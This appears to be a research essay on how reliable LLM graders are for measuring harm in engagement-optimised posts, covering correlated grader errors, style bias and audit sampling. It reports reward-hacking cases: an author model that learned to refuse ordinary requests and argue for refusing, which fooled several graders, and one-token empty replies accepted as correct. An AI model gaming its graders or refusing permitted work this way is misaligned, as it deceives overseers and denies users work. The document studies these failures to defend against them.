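Rewriting the text before grading can make it less familiar to the grader. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in one style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 18.7 points to 7.2. Li, Sun and colleagues cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% by removing stylistic traces, but in their test against human verdicts, paraphrasing made the bias slightly worse. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing two words with synonyms made graders less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Rewriting would invalidate an engagement score, because style is part of what makes a post engaging. It suits a harm grader better, provided that it leaves every claim intact, because a false claim such as an invented death toll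 remains false in a different style.

In the test by Li, Sun and colleagues, calibration produced the largest reduction, from 17.8 points to 7.3. This method estimates a grader's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusts its verdicts accordingly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly propose subtracting the estimated bias from a grader's scores. For a trend, researchers need to estimate the bias at both the start and end of training, as they do for any other grader error.

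Suppose a harm grader from the author's family flags 3% of posts at the start and 4% at the end, while outside graders average 4% and 7%. At the start, the family's grader flags three-quarters as many posts as the outside graders. If its leniency had stayed the same and false positives were negligible, it would have flagged about 5.25% at the end. It flagged only 4%, which suggests that it became more lenient as the author changed. In a batch of 1,000 posts, the final three-point gap is about 30 posts, few enough for people to read and decide which graders are right.

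## When does a second grader share the first one's mistakes?

Choosing a held-out grader from an unrelated family deals with family preference, but two unrelated graders can still be wrong about the same posts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, suggests that models from different developers err alike because they share much of their training data, have similar architectures and are refined with similar human feedback. If two graders agree that a post is harmless, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that their agreement can't show which.

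Error correlation measures how far two graders' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same outputs. If each grader is wrong on a share *p* of outputs and the correlation is ρ, both are wrong on a share

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two graders each miss 20% of false posts. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% of false posts get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, which is typical of the studies below, 10.4% get past both, so the second grader misses about half of the false posts that the first missed.

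### An exploit that fooled two more graders

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as its standard of quality. gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores and serve as the training graders. Some graders learned only the scores, while others also learned to reproduce the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score, which is called distillation. During optimisation, gpt-oss-120b graded the author models' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

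With graders that had learned only the scores, the training score climbed towards 9 while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With distilled graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose, though the gpt-oss-120b score improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply. Anyone looking only at the two curves would have concluded that the training worked.

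Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from one of the successful authors, a Llama-3.1-8B model, and found them worthless as answers. The model refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and added text arguing that refusing was correct. gpt-oss-120b's instructions already told it to mark down any text crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues tried several stronger warnings, but none worked.

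The same author scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. This was higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The exploit still worked even though the prompts, grader and grading format were all different. The author scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, but another Llama author, trained with a distilled grader that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on them with a similar strategy.

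Distillation seems to have been necessary for the transfer to gpt-oss-120b. The table compares three training graders by how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement:

| Training grader | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result for the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 85.9 | Both scores rose |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on the scores only | 85.1 | Only the training score stayed high |
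| Qwen3-14B, trained on the scores and given rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Only the training score stayed high |

Agreement on ordinary answers therefore didn't predict whether an exploit would transfer. One plausible explanation is that a distilled grader learns to be persuaded by the same arguments as its teacher, so an author that learns to persuade one can persuade the other. Another is that the undistilled graders had cruder flaws, which the authors found first and never needed to look beyond. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

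This result also has limits as evidence about independent graders. The training graders learned from gpt-oss-120b, so that model was held out only in the sense that it never rewarded the author directly. GPT-4.1 had no known part in the training, but OpenAI makes it as well as gpt-oss-120b. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a grader, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more stable. A second run with Gemini would have shown whether the exploit also works on another developer's model. The two Qwen-based authors did not reach the Llama author's level, so even with a distilled grader the outcome depends on the author.

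### Empty answers that several developers' graders accept

Graders with no such teaching relationship can share a flaw too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across one when a training run collapsed. Their author had begun to reply with stock opening phrases and no answer, and Qwen2.5-72B kept rewarding it. They then tested ten empty replies, such as a punctuation mark or an announcement that a solution would follow, on graders from several developers. Each grader also saw the question and the correct answer. These are the acceptance rates over five sets of questions:

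| Grader | Average | Highest for any reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All five graders have the flaw, but to such different degrees that a swap can expose it or miss most of it. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B accepted one stock phrase 90.8% of the time, GPT-4o 53.6% and Claude 6.4%. If an author had learned to send only that phrase, GPT-4o would still have passed more than half of its replies, while Claude's grades would have made the collapse obvious. But a grader that resists an exploit on one task may not resist it on another. On harder maths problems, Claude accepted the same phrase 44.5% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o.

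Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal the problem. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). Targeted training fixed the problem, though this works only for flaws that someone has already noticed. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 truncated answers, labelled as wrong, to the training data for a 7-billion-parameter grader. It then accepted 0.1% of the empty replies and still agreed well with people.

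### How many votes is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures shared error with a formula from survey statistics. Suppose *k* graders have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*

For *n* graders with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

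*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Kohli tested nine graders from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the grader decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and a grader counted as wrong when it differed from their majority. The average error correlation was 0.391, so

*n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

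The nine graders provided about as much evidence as two independent graders would. Adding more graders of the same kind would barely help, because the formula's effective number of independent graders cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here, and five graders already give 1.96.

The shared errors also appeared in the verdicts. On 51 pairs, all nine graders were wrong, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and roughly 94% for a panel with unrelated errors. When all nine graders agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the graders by accuracy hardly helped.

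People did better by the same measure. Kohli drew ten human labels per item on each of three datasets, and these were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours people somewhat, since the human panel had one more member and the majority view of the same annotators set the correct answers. When a sentence pair is ambiguous, models marked wrong together may share a defensible reading that most people didn't. But ambiguity can't explain all of the models' shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

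### What a second grader adds

Most engagement experiments would add one grader, not eight. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, provide figures for that case from a product-labelling project at Amazon. Seven models from seven families checked whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its colour, and each model worked with three different prompts. The error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. For two graders, the formula gives

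within a family: 2 / (1 + 0.53) ≈ 1.3 votes

across families: 2 / (1 + 0.34) ≈ 1.5 votes

"Within a family" means the same model with a different prompt here, because each family supplied only one model. Kohli's panel included two models each from OpenAI and Meta, which fills in the case of a sibling model:

| Second grader | Source | Error correlation | Effective votes from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
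| Same model, new prompt | Scarinci and colleagues | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| Different model, same developer | Kohli | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| Different developer | Kohli | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Different developer | Scarinci and colleagues | 0.34 | 1.49 |

The two studies used different tasks, so only comparisons within each study are exact. In both, a grader from another developer adds between 0.4 and 0.5 of a vote. In the Amazon project, three model families with one prompt each reached an average accuracy of 91.8%, while one family with three prompts reached 89.9%.

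The 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they were right 95.2% of the time, three percentage points better than the best single combination. That is more encouraging than Kohli's result, but the reference labels are biased in the panel's favour. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label because the panel's majority agreed with it. Any mistake shared by the panel and the original label therefore counted as a correct answer, and the true error correlation may be higher than 0.34. An expert audited 400 of these cases and overturned 12, but none of the 100 on which the panel was unanimous. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% among unanimous verdicts.

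A stronger second grader is not necessarily a more independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5 points. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy. On both leaderboards, more accurate models had more similar errors. Upgrading a grader is usually still worthwhile because more accurate models make fewer errors, but two excellent graders may both be wrong on the cases that remain.

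### Why a vanished gain says more than a surviving one

Suppose an author's score has risen with its training grader, and the researchers think it equally likely that the gain is real or that it comes from exploitation. They re-score the outputs with a held-out grader that confirms 90% of real gains. How much they learn depends on how often an exploit of the training grader also fools the held-out one:

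| Share of exploits that fool both graders | If the gain survives, chance that it is real | If the gain vanishes, chance that it was exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 64% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. When the graders' errors overlap moderately, a gain that survives the swap is only weak evidence of a real improvement, but a gain that vanishes is still fairly strong evidence of an exploit. An exploit survives only if the held-out grader makes the same error, which is more likely when the graders' errors are more alike. A real gain vanishes only if the held-out grader misses the improvement, and shared errors don't cause that. If the graders share nearly all their flaws, the swap provides no evidence either way.

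A gain can disappear under a second grader for other reasons. Two engagement graders can represent audiences with different tastes, without either being wrong. A noisy grader can also miss a small improvement, and El and Zou's social-media gains were only 2 to 8 percentage points. As with score curves, a clear reversal is stronger evidence than a gain that disappears.

Selection also makes average error correlations a poor predictor of shared mistakes on optimised text. Kohli's 0.391 describes how often graders err together on sentences that nobody wrote to fool them. Optimisation pushes the author model towards whatever its training grader overrates. Whether the second grader also overrates the resulting text depends on whether it shares that particular weakness, not on its average correlation with the first.

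### What makes a grader more independent?

Lineage is the first thing to check, and it includes more than the developer. A grader is a poor check on another if it supplied the other's training labels or reasoning, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Graders from different developers can also make the same errors. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best grader from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports a similar limit across 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when simple classifiers read the verdict from the models' internal activity, but did not shrink the blind spot that both models shared.

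Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers can't easily use it to choose graders. They can instead train a grader on examples of a known flaw, as Zhao and colleagues did. A different type of model may still share the first grader's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a cheaper decision model called Jev Choice. The median verdict of three language models repeated at least 82 of them. Some of these may not be errors, since a single reference label can be wrong when several confident graders disagree with it.

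Rewording the prompt does little to stop graders from sharing mistakes. When Kohli gave the whole panel a differently phrased question, and then the same question with its options reversed, the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the graders to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli never gave different graders different prompts, which might have helped more. Changing the information in the prompt can matter far more than changing its wording. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the reply and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty replies on school arithmetic dropped from 87.6% to zero. Removing the question is less suitable when a grader needs it to understand the reply.

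Giving graders a trustworthy source helps most with factual errors. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number or a name in each. Three small graders, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, judged the altered statements from memory. Their misses correlated at 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. All three graders accepted the same 15.9% of the wrong numbers that GPT-4o could detect, about three times the share expected if their errors were independent. When given a trusted source, the three graders never all accepted the same false statement.

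Each of those statements differed from its source by a single fact, which makes the comparison easy. A set of 190 false scientific claims was a harder test. Unanimous misses on these fell from 10 to none when the graders could read the published abstract, though a correlation of 0.11 remained. Zhou and Lin also tested three much larger models from the same families on these claims. Without a source, the larger models unanimously accepted 21 false claims, compared with 10 for the small ones, which fits the finding that better models can have more similar errors.

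Giving graders a source can also make them miss errors. When the false statements contradicted themselves, a majority of the small graders accepted about 1% of them from memory, but 14% when they had a source to compare. They seem to have checked each statement against the source and paid less attention to whether it made sense. A harm grader that can see the article could similarly confirm every figure in a post and miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from those figures.

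The most independent checks don't use a language model. For the Ellery posts, a short program could extract every number and look for it in the article. It would wrongly flag the 3 in "3 things to know", but persuasive wording couldn't stop it from flagging an invented death toll. Such a program can be useful even if it is inaccurate overall, as long as its mistakes have different causes from the graders' mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, even a crude count of outputs that declined the request would have exposed the exploit. Human labels are the broadest outside check, though people also make some of the same mistakes as one another.

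### Do these correlations apply to harm labels?

None of the correlations above comes from harm labels on posts written to win engagement, so they are a reason for caution, not a correction factor. If a correlation of 0.34 did carry over, it would matter a great deal for rare harms. Suppose two harm graders each wrongly flag 3% of harmless posts, or about 30 in every 1,000. The second grader would repeat about one of the first's 30 errors if their errors were uncorrelated, but about 11 if the correlation were 0.34.

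*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of unsafe responses to prompts in Bengali, compares two harm graders on 15,822 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 53.6% of them unsafe, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 50.0% unsafe. Their kappa was 0.787, which at these rates means they agreed on about 89% of responses. The study concludes that its findings are not an artefact of one grader. The grader swap supports this for quirks peculiar to Claude, but it can't rule out mistakes that Claude and Gemini share.

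The same level of agreement would be less reassuring where harm is rare. The two graders disagreed on roughly 11% of the Bengali responses. If two graders disagreed on just 1% of El and Zou's 1,024 test posts, that would be about 10 posts, or nearly a third of the 32-post rise in Qwen's measured disinformation.

Whether graders share mistakes also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different graders often gave contrasting verdicts on the same text, so in some categories the main problem is disagreement rather than shared error. Averaging the graders' scores doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average score of several safety graders still had no clear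 correlation with human ratings.

Two graders would probably share fewer mistakes on El and Zou's disinformation probe than on their probe for unsafe encouragement. The disinformation probe compares a social-media post with its article, so it resembles the tests in which a source removed most shared misses. The probe for unsafe encouragement has no equivalent reference, because an article about a dangerous stunt doesn't settle whether a post about it encourages imitation. Two graders may well make the same questionable judgment about what counts as encouragement.

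Measuring shared error also requires a standard for what counts as an error, and people don't always agree on one. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 outputs as harmful, a second marked 103, and the model grader marked 163. The grader raises at least 60 false alarms by the second person's labels, but its total is almost the same as the first person's. A second grader whose labels closely matched the first person's would appear to share those errors if researchers used the second person's labels as the standard, and to make few errors if they used the first person's.

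Noise in the standard that models are compared against inflates the correlation between their errors for the same reason. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited jobs and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. These differences correlated at about 0.65 even between models from different companies. But if the human rating is off, every model's difference shifts together, so part of that 0.65 comes from error in the human rating. The forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, have the same weakness. Two ideal forecasters who both gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated "errors", because both errors would depend only on how the coin landed.

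As Zhou and Lin did, researchers can avoid the dispute over standards for factual harm by planting the errors themselves. They could take 300 accurate posts from the start of optimisation and 300 from the end, change one figure in each, and give both harm graders the altered posts with the original articles. They would then measure the share of the first grader's misses that the second also misses. If the second grader misses 10% of all altered posts but 50% of those that got past the first, its agreement that a post is clean is much weaker evidence than its overall accuracy suggests. A higher share among the later posts would mean that the author's new style makes false figures harder for both graders to catch.

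## Is the rise in harm real, or has the harm grader been misled?

The author model is unlikely to learn to exploit the harm grader directly, because the grader's verdicts don't affect its training. This protection disappears if researchers also use the harm grader to filter or penalise posts during training. El and Zou suggest something similar for future work, with probes that detect and suppress bad behaviour while the author model trains. Those probes would then be training graders, and the final harm count would need a different grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that methods which keep whichever output a harm grader rates most harmful tend to accumulate outputs that the grader has wrongly flagged.

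Even without such an incentive, optimisation can change the tone, length, detail and confidence of the posts. The harm grader may then make more mistakes, or different ones, because the posts are unlike the earlier ones.

### How changing error rates bend the harm curve

A rise in the grader's false-positive rate can make a constant harm rate appear to climb steeply. Suppose 2% of posts are harmful throughout and the grader misses half of them. If its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%, the measured harm rate almost doubles, from 2.0% to 3.9%.

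A rise in the grader's false-negative rate can hide a doubling of true harm. If true harm goes from 2% to 4% while the false-negative rate rises from 20% to 60% and the false-positive rate stays at 1%, the measured harm rate is 2.6% both times.

The two kinds of error don't have equal influence. With *h*, *a* and *b* again standing for the true harm rate and the false-positive and false-negative rates, and with 1 for the start of optimisation and 2 for the end, the change in the measured rate is exactly

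(*h*₂ − *h*₁)(1 − *a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *h*₂)(*a*₂ − *a*₁) − *h*₂(*b*₂ − *b*₁)

The first term is the real change, shrunk by the grader's initial errors. The second comes from extra false positives and the third from extra false negatives. When 2% of the final posts are harmful, each one-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 0.98 points to the measured rate, while each one-point rise in the false-negative rate removes only 0.02. A slight rise in the false-positive rate can therefore create a convincing trend, but it takes a large rise in the false-negative rate to hide a real one. An increase of about three percentage points in gpt-4o's false-positive rate on Qwen's posts could account for all of Qwen's rise in measured disinformation.

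### How sensitive are safety graders to style?

*Know Thy Judge* tested four openly available safety graders on 100 model responses, half of them harmful. Another language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them in at least 99% of cases. The story versions caused the most trouble:

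| Safety grader | False negatives, original | False negatives, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

(The paper's text puts WildGuard's increase in false negatives at 12 points, but its table gives 10.)

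With these error rates, the two classifiers would show opposite trends in harm. If 2% of an author's posts were harmful throughout and the author drifted into storytelling, the HarmBench classifier's measured rate would fall from about 23% to 15%, while LLaMA Guard's would rise from about 14% to 20%. The real effect on news posts is probably smaller, because the test responses came from a dataset built around harmful requests, where false positives are more likely than in ordinary news. Each error rate also rests on only 50 responses, so LLaMA Guard's extra false positives amount to three responses.

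The other two styles had less effect. Formal news doubled the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate to 24% but barely affected the other graders. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four. This doesn't rule out that the list style misled the grader of the Ellery post, because these four graders were used to detect dangerous content in general, not numbers missing from an article.

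Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders from five model families on a different task, choosing the safer of two answers. Their 2,303 pairs of answers covered misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that differed only in a surface feature, so the right verdict was always a tie. Adding a refusal-style apology at the start had the largest effect. GPT-4o preferred the copy with the apology by a net 83 percentage points, even though the harmful text that followed was identical. Command R preferred the copy without the apology by a net 49 points.

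They also ran a more realistic test, in which they compared answers from two different models and altered all the answers from one of them. Adding an apology raised that model's win rate by 13 points when GPT-4o was the grader. Longer wording with the same meaning changed no grader's result by more than 2.5 points, which suggests that length alone is not a serious problem.

The biggest bias in this study involved responses that open with an apology. News posts rarely do, so that bias probably matters little for engagement experiments. Citing a made-up source is closer to what happens in those experiments, and it lowered a model's win rate by 7 points when GPT-4o was the grader. But a made-up source is itself a false claim, so GPT-4o may have been right to penalise it.

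The graders that agreed most with people were not always the hardest to sway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined three graders whose biases partly offset one another into a panel. This panel was more robust than most single graders, but apologies still influenced it.

Later tests suggest that the problem varies by grader and by type of text. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the tone of replies while keeping the content fixed. Most of their eight graders barely reacted, but the two weakest reversed about 2% of their correct verdicts. Prompting the grader to judge only the content cut the worst error they found about tenfold. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven graders on Chinese text and reports that errors depended on the combination of harm category and text form. A published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a particular harm grader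 will handle an author's new style.

### Rewriting the posts to isolate style

Researchers can measure that reaction directly by changing the style of a post while keeping its claims. Comparing each post with a single rewrite is not enough, because the language model that does the rewriting also makes changes nobody requested, such as correcting typos, and these can affect the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed this for reward models. When a language model reversed the sentiment of some answers and then reversed it back, the reward scores did not return to their original distribution.

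Their solution is to rewrite twice and compare only the rewritten versions. For a harm grader, let *y* be a post by the optimised author. Let *p* be its rewrite in the author's original, plainer style, and let *s* be a rewrite of *p* back into the optimised style. Let *R* be 1 if the harm grader flags a text and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of style is the average over many posts of

*R*(*s*) − *R*(*p*)

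Both *p* and *s* have passed through the rewriting model, so its side effects should largely cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. A yes-or-no harm label meets the second condition only roughly, because a side effect can change the label only on borderline posts.

Suppose the harm grader flags 5% of posts rewritten in the optimised style and 3% of the same posts rewritten in the plain style. The difference in style then accounts for two percentage points of measured harm. The optimised style might cause false alarms, or the plain style might hide false claims, so someone has to read the posts that got different verdicts to find out which version the grader judged correctly. A short program can confirm that both rewrites kept every figure.

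The method suits harms that consist of false claims, but not populism, where the style is part of the harm. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained author's speech attacks "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". A neutral rewrite would remove the language the grader should detect.

### Checking each claim against the article

The most direct check for invented facts is to split a post into separate claims and compare each one with the article. The Ellery post, for example, says that 23 people were injured and that the owners knew the building was a death trap, and the grader would check these as two claims. A dramatic tone should influence the verdict less if the grader sees the claims one at a time in plain words.

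In El and Zou's sales task, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised silicone, which the product description never mentions. A claim check would catch the silicone, but it could neither confirm nor refute "high-quality materials", which might still mislead a buyer.

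Claim-level checks also separate two explanations that a count of bad posts combines. If each figure has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the share of posts with at least one wrong figure among *n* is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each figure has a 1% chance of being wrong, 2.0% of posts with two figures contain an error, compared with 4.9% of posts with five. An author that learned to use more figures could therefore produce a rise as large as Qwen's even if its error rate per figure stayed the same. Readers would still see more false posts, so the rise would be real, but limiting the number of figures might be the remedy.

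Accuracy per claim can also fall as texts get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), about 94.5% of the claims in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. An author model that has the article in its context may lose less accuracy. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by reporting errors per post, errors per claim and the average number of claims.

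A claim that doesn't appear in the article may still be true, because a language model's training data also covers real events. "Unsupported" is therefore more accurate than "false" for such claims. A post can also mislead when every claim in it is supported, for instance by describing a fire without mentioning that it has been put out.

### Narrow questions for populism and encouragement

Comparing a speech with its source text can't settle whether the speech is populist. El and Zou's untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", and both trained versions added that the radical left was assaulting it. A candidate's biography might be compatible with either wording. El and Zou count populism as harmful because it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people, but they accept that it can also reflect genuine public feeling. Whether a rise in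 populism is a rise in harm therefore depends on their definition of harm as well as on the grader.

A narrow question makes the definition explicit. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that a grader could judge whether a text contains a specified kind of content instead of rating how safe it is. For a campaign speech, the question might be whether it accuses a named group of attacking the country. People can easily check the answer, and it depends less on general impressions of tone. But each question covers only one kind of content, so researchers need several. They also need to fix the wording before they see the results.

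Subtle encouragement of risk is even harder to judge. In El and Zou's small hand check, gpt-4o missed four of ten posts that people considered unsafe encouragement. El and Zou attribute the misses to indirect or seemingly supportive language. It might help to ask whether a post presents a dangerous act as admirable, invites readers to try it, or leaves out an injury that the article reports. A grader can check the last of these against the article. The first depends heavily on judgement, and human labels are the best available check on it.

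A narrow question also works only if the grader applies it as written. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the prompt defined safety differently from the definition they had learned. So gpt-4o may have flagged some posts for invented accusations, even though El and Zou's disinformation probe was narrowly worded. Researchers can test this with posts that contain correct figures and an invented accusation.

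### What can toxicity classifiers measure?

A conventional toxicity classifier scores text for rudeness or abuse and follows no written instructions. It works for insults, slurs and threats but not for invented facts, because a politely worded post with the wrong death toll contains nothing toxic.

Wan and colleagues scored tweets with Perspective API, which has long been the standard choice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. It scores text without context and processes only the first 501 characters. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human labels of incivility was at most 0.33 (F1 is an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect). It is therefore a poor substitute for a populism probe.

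Its definition of toxicity is also poorly suited to engagement experiments. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the tool, defines a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion. Yet Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

The Perspective classifier is not a fixed standard, because Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An experiment that scored its early posts before such an update and its late posts afterwards could find a trend caused entirely by the update. Scoring all the posts at the same time avoids this. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, so nobody will be able to use it after that to repeat an experiment like Wan and colleagues'.

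A classifier can also serve as a first filter. In *DART* (2026), a toxicity classifier picked out answers that had become more toxic after a stage of training, and a language model then decided which of them had become more harmful. The two steps identified 435 cases, or 26.8% of the test set. Filtering first saves grading effort, but it misses harm expressed in mild language.

### Labelling the harm before the experiment

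*MemeEconomy* measures harm without using a model to grade each choice. In each round, a language model reads a news article and a discussion thread about a real viral event, then picks one of several existing memes and a forum to post it in. The researchers had already sorted the memes into five tiers, one of them for harmful content, so the harm rate is the share of picks from that tier. Under survival pressure, which included a threat of elimination, the rate rose by an average of 14.83 percentage points across ten models (95% interval 10.4 to 19.3).

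GPT-5 helped assign the tiers, so this still relied partly on a model grader. Three people who had moderated Reddit forums checked 600 of the images, and agreement on the harmful tier was 94.3%. Each image keeps the same label in both conditions, so a change in the models' writing style can't change how often the labels are wrong.

Fixed labels can still distort a trend if pressure changes which mislabelled images the models pick. The researchers later examined 380 picks from the harmful tier and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 to be merely edgy. This count combines all the picks, so it doesn't show how much of the 14.83-point rise consists of genuinely harmful memes.

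The design gives up a good deal in exchange for stable labels. A model that chooses among existing images can't invent a death toll or find a new way to mislead, and these are the behaviours that an experiment like El and Zou's aims to detect. The designers also set the payoff themselves. If *b* is a meme's base popularity, a meme posted in its best-suited forum earns 6*b*. A harmful one has a 30% chance of removal, which costs 4*b*, so its expected payoff is

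0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*

Harmful memes had somewhat higher base popularity on average, but the best harmful option was worth less than the best humorous one in all 98 events. The models were therefore choosing a worse option when they picked a harmful meme, and no audience had trained them to do so.

A follow-up with three models tested the sources of pressure separately. An instruction to pursue popularity aggressively had no clear effect on the rate of harmful picks (−2.0 points, interval −12.2 to +8.2), while a calmly worded elimination rule raised it by 9.2 points (1.0 to 17.3). *MemeEconomy* is therefore better evidence about threats of elimination than about the pursuit of engagement.

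Researchers could adapt the idea of fixed labels to an author model that writes its own posts. They would prepare pairs of posts that differ in one fact, such as whether 14 or 23 people were injured at Ellery, and calculate the probability that every saved version of the author model assigns to each post, given the article. If the false post became relatively more probable during optimisation, changes in a harm grader's errors could not explain the shift. The test would cover only the falsehoods the researchers thought to write.

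## How many outputs must people read, and which ones?

Researchers can estimate the true harm rate at the start and end of training by comparing human labels with the harm grader's verdicts on a sample of posts, so nobody has to read every post. How the researchers choose the sample determines what the labels measure.

In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 10 of them harmful, the grader flags 38 posts, 8 of them rightly, and passes 962, including 2 harmful ones. An audit could produce any of these figures:

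| Posts drawn from | What the labels estimate | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | Share of flags that are right | 8/38 = 21% |
| Unflagged posts | Share of non-flags that are right | 960/962 = 99.8% |
| Harmful posts | Sensitivity (1 minus the false-negative rate) | 8/10 = 80% |
| Harmless posts | Specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) | 960/990 = 97% |

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of such an audit. If people label ten flags and ten non-flags from this batch, they will find about 12 of the 20 verdicts correct, or 60%, although the grader judges 96.8% of all the posts correctly. For this reason, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), whose audit oversamples rare categories, reports precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity) instead of accuracy.

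Sampling posts by their true status is harder than sampling them by the grader's verdict, because nobody knows a post's true status until someone has read it. Researchers usually label a random batch and sort the posts afterwards. If 1% of posts are harmful, a batch of 500 contains about five harmful ones.

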